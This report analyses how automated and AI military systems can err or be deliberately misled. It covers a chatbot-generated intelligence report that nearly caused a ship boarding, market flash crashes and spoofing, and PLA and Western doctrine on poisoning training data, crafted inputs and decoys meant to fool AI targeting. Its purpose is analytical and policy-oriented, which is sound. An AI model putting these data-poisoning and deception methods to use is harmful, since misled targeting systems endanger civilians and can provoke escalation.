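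The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that the story relies on four anonymous sources. Some details come from only one or two of them. In the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), all four described plans to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Only one called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war".

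The error passed through four stages, according to accounts of CNN's reporting by the Hindustan Times and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*:

1. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo.
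3. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, then sent it out.
4. Commanders treated the report as accurate and began preparing to board.

The error gained most of its credibility at the third stage. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* reports, citing CNN, that military officials trust this kind of document. The standard format hid the chatbot's role and made it look as if an analyst had weighed the evidence. In Jervis's terms, a well-prepared report had been an index of careful analysis because it took effort to write. AI made that index much easier to fake, even for an analyst who did not mean to deceive anyone.

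Just before the planned boarding, officials examined the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's role and its mistake, and stopped the operation. The accounts do not explain why they looked again. This matters because a routine check would probably catch the next error too, but one person's lucky suspicion might not. The ship's slow pace also gave officials a chance to re-examine the report, which a Patriot crew would not have had.

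The Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Without knowing what the cargo was, outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot confused two similar materials or invented the connection. The Pentagon and the special operations command in the Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions. This was an error rather than an attack, since no source suggested that an opponent had planted anything.

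In 1993 the United States alleged that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. An inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. Human analysts can therefore make a similar mistake without AI, and a single incident in 2026 cannot show whether chatbots make such mistakes more common.

One of CNN's sources, as relayed by Știrile ProTV, said that such fabrications had happened before in the intelligence community. Some older officials said that AI had increased the pressure to produce reports quickly, and several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without questioning them enough. These are opinions without figures, but they connect speed and trust within one process.

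Different parts of the US government use different tools and have no single standard for checking their output, according to the Hindustan Times. A rule that every report must identify which conclusions came from a chatbot and link to the original intelligence would have helped commanders question this report before aircraft took off. The rule would give less protection if an opponent had falsified the manifest itself, because the links would then lead to a document that supported the false conclusion.

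## Evidence from automated markets and network defence

Automated markets and network defence provide evidence that is hard to get from accidents, which involve no opponent, or from wars, which leave few public records. Programs that trade shares or defend computer networks react within a fraction of a second and face people who are trying to deceive them. Market records are also very precise. At a hearing published as U.S. Senate's *Examining the Efficiency, Stability, and Integrity of the U.S. Capital Markets* (2011), Senator Carl Levin presented a printout of more than 29,000 orders, changes, trades and cancellations for one company's shares in a single second.

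### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The official account of the flash crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC. Its summary, reproduced in Can Turtles Fly's blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), traces the crash to a mutual fund that was selling E-minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

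| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program starts to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who use very fast programs, sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they have built up, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | These traders make over 27,000 trades but add only about 200 contracts to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
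| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software stops E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| 2:45–3:00 | Some individual shares keep falling, and a few trade for a penny |
| About 3:00 | Most prices are back to normal |

The fund had set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, so the heavy trading did not mean that there were plenty of buyers, as it often does. Their 27,000 trades alone would have raised the program's sales target for the next minute by about 2,400 contracts, although they had added only 200 to their holdings. The program sold the first 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In a similar earlier sale, the fund used people as well as programs that took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 took more than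 five hours.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compared the fast traders' behaviour with that of the previous three days and found that their trading pattern did not change as prices fell. The crash did not require a malfunction, which fits the flash war argument that systems can do damage together even when each works as designed. The paper isn't fully independent support for the official account, which drew on an early version of the same research.

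### Navinder Sarao's false orders

The official summary of the flash crash of 6 May 2010 describes no attack. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with spoofing the E-mini futures market that day. In trading, spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. Such orders are deceptive signals rather than false data, because the exchange displays them accurately but other traders wrongly conclude that somebody wants to sell.

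According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao's program placed four to six very large sell orders at a time and kept repricing them slightly too high for anyone to accept. On the day of the crash, it changed its orders more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded. The orders made up 20–29% of all E-mini sell orders before Sarao cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time, just before the steepest fall.

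Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, and the court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. The CFTC (2015) had alleged that this imbalance helped create the conditions for the crash. But *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) calls it "highly unlikely" that his orders caused it. The researchers examined every order, timed to the millisecond, and found that orders as far from the current price as his had little or no effect on later prices. They think the fund's sale and an already nervous market are enough to explain the crash.

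Sarao's admission is good evidence of what he did, but he could not know how other people's programs had reacted. The court found that he had manipulated the price on at least 12 days, and the flash crash happened on only one of them, so his orders were not enough to cause a crash by themselves. They may still have contributed. Aldrich and colleagues concede that some programs might have been tracking orders far from the market price and withdrawn from the market because of them. Nobody outside the trading firms can see those programs' instructions, so even perfect timing data cannot settle whether Sarao's orders contributed.

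Sarao's exploitation of the market is much better established than its role in the crash. It also doesn't conflict with the finding that distant orders barely move prices. He tried to manipulate the market tens of thousands of times, and the court made him give up about $12.9 million in gains, which is less than $650 per attempt if he made at least 20,000 attempts. An opponent who can repeat a deception this often can profit from very small errors.

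### The false message about the White House

At 1:07:50 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press's Twitter account posted a false report that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. The US government later charged members of the Syrian Electronic Army, a group supporting Syria's government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* alleges that the group stole passwords with deceptive emails and that one member sent the message. It doesn't name the news organisation, but CTV News' *US indicts 3 members of Syrian Electronic Army for hacking* identifies it as the Associated Press.

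The Dow Jones index of American shares fell 145 points, or about 1%, and recovered about four minutes later, according to *Don't make a hash of it!* in The Trade. The S&P 500 fell 0.9%, briefly cutting the value of its shares by $136 billion, The Week reports.

It is less clear whether software read the message and started the selling. *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* (Rogow, 2013) attributes the selling to a program that searched news for combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House", but notes that regulators had not identified the firm behind it. In *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013), the market-data analyst Eric Hunsader points out that the first high-frequency traders reacted 15 seconds after the message. Most trading programs respond within milliseconds, so he thinks people sold first and the programs then followed the falling price.

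Hunsader's evidence about timing is stronger, though it does not rule out a slower news-reading program. If he is right, the false message deceived people, and their sales then misled software that may never have read the message. Checking the message's wording would not have protected that software, because it was reacting to a real fall in price.

People could have spotted the fake. The Conversation's *Why the AP hack is likely to happen again* notes that the message capitalised "Explosions" and used the president's first name, which was not the agency's usual style, and that no other source confirmed it. Looking for a second report would have taken only a little longer, but a trader who waited risked selling after everybody else. The deception depended on a trusted source and on the risk traders took by stopping to check, so the case supports the claims about both trust and speed.

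### Blocking the wrong computer

An automated network defence often has to identify the attacker. Computers send data over the internet in packets, each labelled with the address it supposedly came from. The sender writes that label and can put somebody else's address on it. Any reply goes to the forged address, so forgery best suits attacks that need no reply, such as flooding a network with traffic. An attacker who needs replies can take over an innocent person's computer and attack from there, so that a genuine address points to the wrong person.

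Suppose a hospital's network automatically blocks any address that sends it suspicious traffic. An attacker could send such traffic using the forged address of an outside laboratory, provoking the network into blocking the laboratory and cutting off the hospital's test results. The attacker doesn't have to break into either network.

The hospital should block on weak evidence, by the threshold formula, if a mistaken block does little harm. It can limit the harm by making blocks expire after a few minutes or by exempting essential partners. An attacker may then forge an exempt address to get past the filter, so those partners need another way to prove who they are.

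Striking back requires much greater certainty than blocking. If hitting an innocent party does ten times as much harm as leaving an attack unanswered, the defender should be more than 91% sure who attacked before retaliating. A program that used its blocking threshold for retaliation would strike far too readily.

### Snowden's account of MonsterMind

In 2014 Edward Snowden, who had leaked secret documents from the US National Security Agency, told *Wired* that the agency was developing a program called MonsterMind. It would watch internet traffic for the start of a foreign attack and automatically block the attack. *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (Schneier, 2014) quotes the magazine as saying that programs of this kind had existed for decades. Snowden said MonsterMind was new because it could also strike back without human involvement.

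Snowden objected to the NSA's MonsterMind because attackers can disguise where they are. In The Register's *Snowden on NSA's MonsterMind TERROR* (2014), he imagines somebody in China making an attack look like it came from Russia: "And then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital." If Russia retaliated, this could become a catalytic war, in which a third party provokes two others into fighting.

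MonsterMind remains an allegation. Zetter (2014) wrote that details were scant, and The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* reported that Snowden had described it as still "in the works". The press reports all rely on the same interview, so they don't corroborate one another. None describes an actual counterattack, let alone one against the wrong party. But the danger Snowden described would apply to any program that retaliated based on an address alone.

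### How well trading halts work

Halts are the best-tested remedy for runaway reactions between automated systems. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) explains the American rules as revised in 2012. A 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 stops the whole stock market for 15 minutes, unless it happens after 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall at any time closes the market for the day.

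The halt in the flash crash was much shorter and covered only the E-mini. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place, and the exchange then held an auction to set a new price. Duffy (2010), testifying for CME, the company that runs the exchange, said the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. That is a fall of more than 1%, and a supervisor would have needed longer than half a second to notice it and press a button, so the halt had to be automatic.

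The official report credits the pause with giving traders and programs time to adjust. This is plausible, since the price stabilised as soon as trading resumed. However, Aldrich and colleagues found another possible cause. Reports of some share trades were increasingly delayed during the crash, and once the delay reached 90 seconds, they were labelled late. The labels appeared shortly after the pause, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could now tell old prices from new ones. The pause may also have made the recovery possible, so one crash cannot show how much the pause achieved by itself.

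After the crash, regulators introduced a five-minute trading halt for any of the main American shares that moved by 10% within five minutes. Levin told the Senate hearing that shares in at least 15 companies still crashed suddenly in the following months. Such halts can limit a crash but not prevent one, because they start only after the price has moved.

China's experience was much worse. On 4 January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% move in its main share index and closure for the day after a 7% move. Both were triggered that day. When trading resumed after the first halt, investors rushed to sell before the market could close for the day, and prices reached the 7% limit in seven minutes, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). Monash Lens gives the time as about two minutes. On 7 January the market closed after only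 29 minutes, CISI's *Circuit breakers* reports. China suspended the rule the next day.

Economists call this rush a magnet effect. In a model described by MIT Sloan, investors dislike being stuck with shares during a halt, so they become less willing to hold them as a halt approaches. Their selling then brings the halt closer. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Kim, Suardi and Zhao) found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to its volatility. Other researchers have found no magnet effect in China, and prices might have fallen as far without the rule. But the design was clearly poor, because the first and second halts were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States, and the market was volatile enough to move two points easily.

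An opponent who knows the limit can also try to reach it deliberately. A trader who benefits from closing the market needs only to push prices far enough to trigger the halt, and frightened investors may help by selling.

### Why enemies cannot share a halt

An exchange can halt trading because every order passes through its computers. Traders have also accepted its rules in advance, and a halt stops them all at once, so none loses by obeying.

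Partial halts worked badly in 2010. When the New York Stock Exchange paused trading in some companies, orders moved to other trading venues and prices kept falling, according to CME Group. Shares in one of these companies, Accenture, briefly traded for a cent. CME had an interest in contrasting this with its own five-second pause, but the official report also warns about uncoordinated halts. Many trading firms' programs paused themselves when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for false data and assess the risk. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but together they removed so many buyers that some remaining sellers found almost nobody to trade with.

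Two hostile armed forces have only this second kind of halt, which each side imposes on its own weapons. No neutral computer sits between a missile battery and its target, and neither side would let an outsider disable its weapons during an attack. The UN Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but it cannot switch off the weapons, and any of its five permanent members can block the demand. An opponent might try to trigger a one-sided pause before attacking, for example by feeding air-defence batteries data so suspicious that they all hold fire at once.

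A commander can halt their own forces, and allies can agree on common limits. Enemies could also agree in advance on a signal to pause, but each would have to believe that the other had stopped, which is difficult to check in seconds.

### Where the comparison with war breaks down

Exchanges can reverse some mistaken trades. After the flash crash, they cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those before the crash. Trades by investors who had sold at a 50% loss were not cancelled, but those investors lost only money. Hunsader said of small crashes like the one in 2013, "No one really gets killed". A mistaken missile launch, however, can kill people before anyone can reverse it.

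Market crashes also tend to limit themselves, because investors usually buy a sound company's shares when they become very cheap, which pushes the price back up. An attack on a warship creates no comparable incentive to make peace. In this respect the flash crash may understate the danger in war, since its quick recovery depended on buyers who stood to profit from it.

In other respects, the market evidence exaggerates the danger. Trading programs react to one another throughout the day, whereas hostile air defences may monitor each other for years without firing. Most weapons also take minutes or hours to reach their targets. The market evidence, like the fast case in the feedback model, therefore applies best to jamming and attacks on computer networks.

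## Military doctrine, exercises and expert judgement

Soldiers and analysts in several countries now write openly about how to mislead an enemy's software. Their writing is good evidence of what some armed forces want to do but weaker evidence of what they can do, and it seldom shows whether the methods would work.

### Chinese plans for "counter-AI warfare"

*To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025), an article in Defense One, describes how China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) thinks about attacking an enemy's AI. It reports that in May 2025 the PLA's official newspaper, PLA Daily, argued that the most reliable approach was to attack the AI's data, algorithms and computing power at the same time.

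Attacks on data include planting false training examples and fitting vehicles with coatings and emitters that make them resemble another type of vehicle. The disguise is meant to imitate that type's radar signature, heat, visual appearance and engine vibration. If it worked, combining several kinds of sensor would give a defender less protection.

Attacks on algorithms use crafted inputs or unexpected manoeuvres that a model handles badly. PLA analysts want planners to test how an enemy's algorithms reach decisions, much as researchers did with the Go-playing program KataGo. However, an army can rarely practise against its enemy's actual software. Attacks on computing power range from bombing data centres to flooding the battlefield with electromagnetic noise that keeps processors busy. Bombing a data centre only stops the system, so it is not exploitation in the sense used here.

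PLA writers also worry about their own automated systems. In April 2025 PLA Daily warned that commanders could become dependent on technology and amplify biases in its training data. It recommended adding deception to simulations and holding war games in which operators practise spotting and overriding bad advice. Instructors would then see when an officer overruled a wrong algorithm and ask the officer why. This training is sensible, but officers who know a game is testing their scepticism will probably be more sceptical than usual.

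China has gone beyond writing about some of this. In August 2023, a PLA drone regiment mixed real and fake targets in its drills and made pilots tell them apart. Chinese companies sell inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts, and equipment that generates false radar targets. China can therefore obtain the tools for physical deception, but their sale is not evidence that they fool American software.

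### Decoy guns at Zhurihe

Singer and Graham's best example is an exercise at Zhurihe, a PLA training ground in the Gobi Desert. One night the Blue Force fired on what it took to be the Red Force's artillery and seemed to destroy it in waves. When Blue began to move to avoid return fire, the controllers halted the exercise and revealed that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units.

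Red's commander explained afterwards that the range was full of decoy guns and "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue had wasted its fire on them and revealed its own positions by shooting.

The exercise is close to a complete case of exploitation, though the loss was only simulated. Singer and Graham write that the decoys tricked Blue's sensors and its AI-assisted targeting, but they do not separate the software's errors from the operators', so it is unclear how much the software contributed to the mistake. Gunners who looked at the same thermal images without AI might also have fired. Finding out would require a second run on the same range with the targeting software switched off.

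The article also doesn't give the exercise's date or the number of decoys, and the explanation comes from the winning commander. The Zhurihe exercise is better evidence that decoys can make artillery reveal its position, as Syrian radars did in 1982, than that decoys can fool AI.

### What Chinese military journals discuss

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND review by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), examined more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025.

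The review confirms that Chinese military writers take machine error seriously. Some fear that an enemy could mislead PLA systems with fake signals, maps and videos. Others worry about hidden backdoors or attacks on computing centres and power plants. The writers also describe "information cocoons", in which software keeps presenting the patterns it has found and users stop looking for other explanations. Some scholars add that people may overlook a machine's errors because they are errors no human would make.

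There is less evidence that the PLA has a large programme to attack foreign AI. The vast majority of the PLA research that Wang and colleagues reviewed was about strengthening China's own weapons and "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. They found conceptual discussion but no concrete results on using AI to speed up decisions or coordinate several machines. Their review and Singer and Graham's article both draw on PLA Daily, so the two sources are not fully independent.

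The RAND researchers could read only the abstracts or summaries of some articles, and they warn that journals may not reflect what units do. They found little discussion of escalation. PLA researchers may have no interest in the subject, discuss it only in secret, or leave it to civilians. If they have neglected it, the PLA is planning to make enemy systems fire at decoys without having thought enough about what the enemy might do next.

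Official Chinese sources remain keen on AI despite caution about errors. Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* reports that, after the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, PLA Daily urged the military to adopt AI faster. A People's Daily article from January 2026, summarised by Chinascope, says that AI-driven electronic warfare is moving from experiments to active deployment, though state newspapers have reason to exaggerate such progress.

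### American and Australian versions

Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas, both serving US Army officers, recommend very similar methods. Their *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day*, published by the Modern War Institute, starts with two historical deceptions. At Cannae in 216 BC, Hannibal let the Romans see a weak centre, then surrounded them when they attacked it. In 1944 the Allies could not hide their preparations to invade France, so they made the build-up look like a threat to Calais instead of Normandy. In both cases the victims saw real forces and misjudged their purpose.

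Askew and Salinas want commanders to deceive enemy AI as Hannibal and the Allies deceived their opponents. They suggest feeding it accurate but misleading data, flooding it with false signals, or confronting it with situations missing from its training. They also want to break the enemy's trust in its AI. This could work even if the software remained accurate, because a staff that no longer believed its system would ignore true warnings. But the historical deceptions targeted people, so they support the argument about software only by analogy.

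Geist and Blumenthal submitted their 2019 article on "fog of war machines" in response to a call for ideas from the heads of a US national commission on AI. New America, a think tank, notes that US and NATO doctrine already contains principles for planning military deception.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* proposes a form of data poisoning: planting false indicators in public sources from which Chinese military models learn. The false indicators could also contaminate American models, since American developers train on public data too.

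An Australian essay on The Forge argues that a country that cannot outspend China on AI should specialise in breaking AI systems. Its two proposed methods, "Data Deserts" and "Inverse Logic", exploit AI's need for data and predictable behaviour. The essay overstates the spending gap, though Australia may well be outspent. It says the United States spent and allocated about $875 billion on AI in 2022, but its own table puts all US defence spending that year at $767 billion and military AI research at no more than $2.5 billion.

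| Evidence | Intent | Capability | Effect on an enemy's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLA Daily and Chinese journals | Strong evidence of interest, less of settled plans | Weak | None |
| Chinese decoys and signal generators on sale | Moderate | Strong for the equipment itself | None |
| Zhurihe exercise | Strong | Moderate | Weak, because the AI's role is unclear |
| American and Australian essays | Weak, because the authors speak for themselves | None | None |

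Public writing could understate or overstate how vulnerable automated military systems are. A force may keep an effective method secret, or advertise an ineffective one to make an enemy distrust a sound system.

### Are centralised armies easier to fool?

Askew and Salinas told Business Insider that centralised forces such as Russia's and China's are easier to deceive through AI, a claim their original essay does not make. The Foreign Policy Research Institute argues more fully, about China, that officers fear contradicting their leaders and therefore filter what they report. A planning model trained on those reports would learn a flattering picture of the PLA, and top-down command would leave few people free to correct it.

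This mechanism is plausible. RYAN, the Soviet warning programme, had a similar problem when officers reported signs that they did not believe. The PLA also has doubts about its officers. According to Wang and colleagues, its list of "five incapables" includes being unable to make independent decisions and being unable to manage unexpected situations.

A model that censorship has made inaccurate may still be hard for an enemy to steer, because the enemy would have to know which way the model was biased and then get suitable false data into it. The Institute also doesn't compare Chinese systems with American ones, which have had serious problems too. The US Army trained Patriot crews to trust their software, and a chatbot's error almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect US operators to check less when a system merges several steps of analysis into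 a single recommendation.

Chinese writers tell commanders to practise overruling machines. An army may repeat such advice because its officers ignore it, so this does not prove that Chinese officers are more sceptical of machines.

The U.S. Army War College's *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* presents decentralised command as an advantage that AI can strengthen. Under mission command, a senior officer states the aim and junior commanders decide how to achieve it. A junior commander who can see the ground may notice that a reported tank is a decoy. But if they all consult the same software, they share its mistakes. A central headquarters can be a single point of failure, but it can compare reports from many units before acting.

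Apparently nobody has given the same false inputs to American, Chinese and Russian military staffs. The aircraft experiment in nine countries included all three nationalities, but it tested ordinary adults. Even a direct comparison would be hard to interpret. If Chinese officers did worse, the reason could be inexperience rather than centralised command, because the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979.

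### The Atlantic Council workshop

Dominika Kunertova's Atlantic Council study, which included the imaginary drone attack on the Baltic region, also covered how opponents might attack NATO's AI. NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist funded it. The study drew on desk research and interviews, followed by an off-the-record meeting of policy and academic experts in Washington. The report does not give the number of participants at the meeting.

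Those consulted thought the likeliest attacks on military AI were:

1. blinding the sensors that supply new data
2. spreading misinformation that fits no pattern the algorithms know
3. damaging undersea cables
4. spying on suppliers' laboratories.

Only the misinformation clearly counts as exploitation. The experts considered people the most vulnerable part of an AI system, ahead of data and algorithms, and computing power the least vulnerable. Their examples of human weaknesses were falling for deceptive emails, thinking in biased ways and losing skills by relying on machines.

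Participants also ranked seven responses to the drone attack. They put diplomacy and electronic warfare first, followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons, such as lasers. They considered economic sanctions too slow for an immediate response. They ranked a nuclear weapon designed to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse last, and considered its use over NATO territory unacceptable. The report presents this as a ranking of how escalatory each response would be, but it also discusses which responses participants preferred and thought probable, so the order is not a clear measure of escalation.

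Kunertova then built four scenarios from two questions: whether AI gives armed forces a real advantage, and whether its spread makes rivals feel more threatened.

| | Rivals feel no more threatened | Rivals feel more threatened |
|---|---|---|
| **AI gives a real advantage** | Guarded opportunism: the most plausible, with familiar risks and more sabotage short of war | Brave new world: less likely but more dangerous, with a greater chance of flash wars |
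| **AI gives no decisive advantage** | AI fatigue: the least likely, used as a baseline | Minority report: hype drives states to race for an imaginary advantage |

The scenarios organise expert opinion but do not test it. The "minority report" scenario is still a useful warning, because an opponent could benefit from exaggerated fears without tampering with any software.

The study's main conclusion is that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability. It considers the risks comparable to existing cyber risks, with worse consequences once forces depend on AI. This comparison is fair for stolen models and altered databases, but it fits decoys and printed patterns less well, since they require no break-in and good computer security would not stop them. Armies have long used decoys and camouflage, though, so the conclusion holds if the comparison includes those older methods.

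But old kinds of weakness can become much worse, for example when many units run copies of the same flawed model. In the study's own "brave new world" scenario, rapid adoption creates new vulnerabilities, which is hard to reconcile with the main finding.

Two of its recommendations could also backfire. It advises NATO to keep the workings of sensitive AI secret, but secrecy gave a classifier little protection in RAND's laboratory tests. It also recommends that allies agree on triggers for a response and delegate authority in advance, so that they do not freeze in a crisis, but an opponent who learned a trigger could set it off deliberately. The advice to train with ambiguous data, degraded sensors and manipulated inputs seems safer, because it prepares people for deception without giving an opponent anything to exploit.

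### What US policy requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023 (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. They must also use the weapons with care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023). Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but supervised systems that defend crewed bases or ships against sudden attack are exempt.

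The policy has always recognised that an enemy might interfere. The 2012 version aimed to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks, and listed enemy cyber attacks among the causes of those failures, as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive leaves a large gap because it covers weapons but not the decision support systems that propose targets. These systems choose which options a person sees, but officials have paid them less attention because they assume that person still makes the decision. Singer and Graham cite the directive as the rule that keeps humans in control, yet it would not cover the kind of targeting software that they say the decoys fooled at Zhurihe. It also would not have applied to the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo.

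Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose closing the gap by making one named person accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets. They would also require operators to review every such target carefully at each stage of targeting, and require systems to keep readable records of their reasoning.

Whether the review is feasible depends on what it covers. US forces struck about 340 targets a day in the 2026 campaign against Iran. If checking one target took ten minutes, seven people working eight-hour shifts could check each day's targets once. But if Maven produced 1,000 recommendations an hour around the clock, checking them all would take 500 people. Reviewing only the targets that commanders plan to strike would be feasible, but it would not catch false negatives.

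US policy has meanwhile moved towards faster adoption of AI. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's new name, issued a strategy for "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes it as one of three memoranda that set a wartime pace for adopting AI. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that in September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply such systems. The Pentagon hopes to establish it by October 2027, but support in Congress looks uncertain, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

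Faster adoption leaves less time to find out how an opponent could mislead a system, though it does not necessarily weaken checks. Whether it does depends partly on a new version of Directive 3000.09, which President Trump ordered on 5 June 2026 and which was due in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Just Security described the update as still pending in July, and no public report of a finished text seems to have appeared by early December.

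A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the danger of shortening tests or limiting human judgement. One of his questions was whether the Pentagon had assessed adversaries' efforts to cause or exploit autonomous weapons incidents to undermine US basing and overflight rights (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). An opponent that lured a US drone into killing civilians in a host country might get US forces expelled from a base there, even if it could not destroy the base itself.
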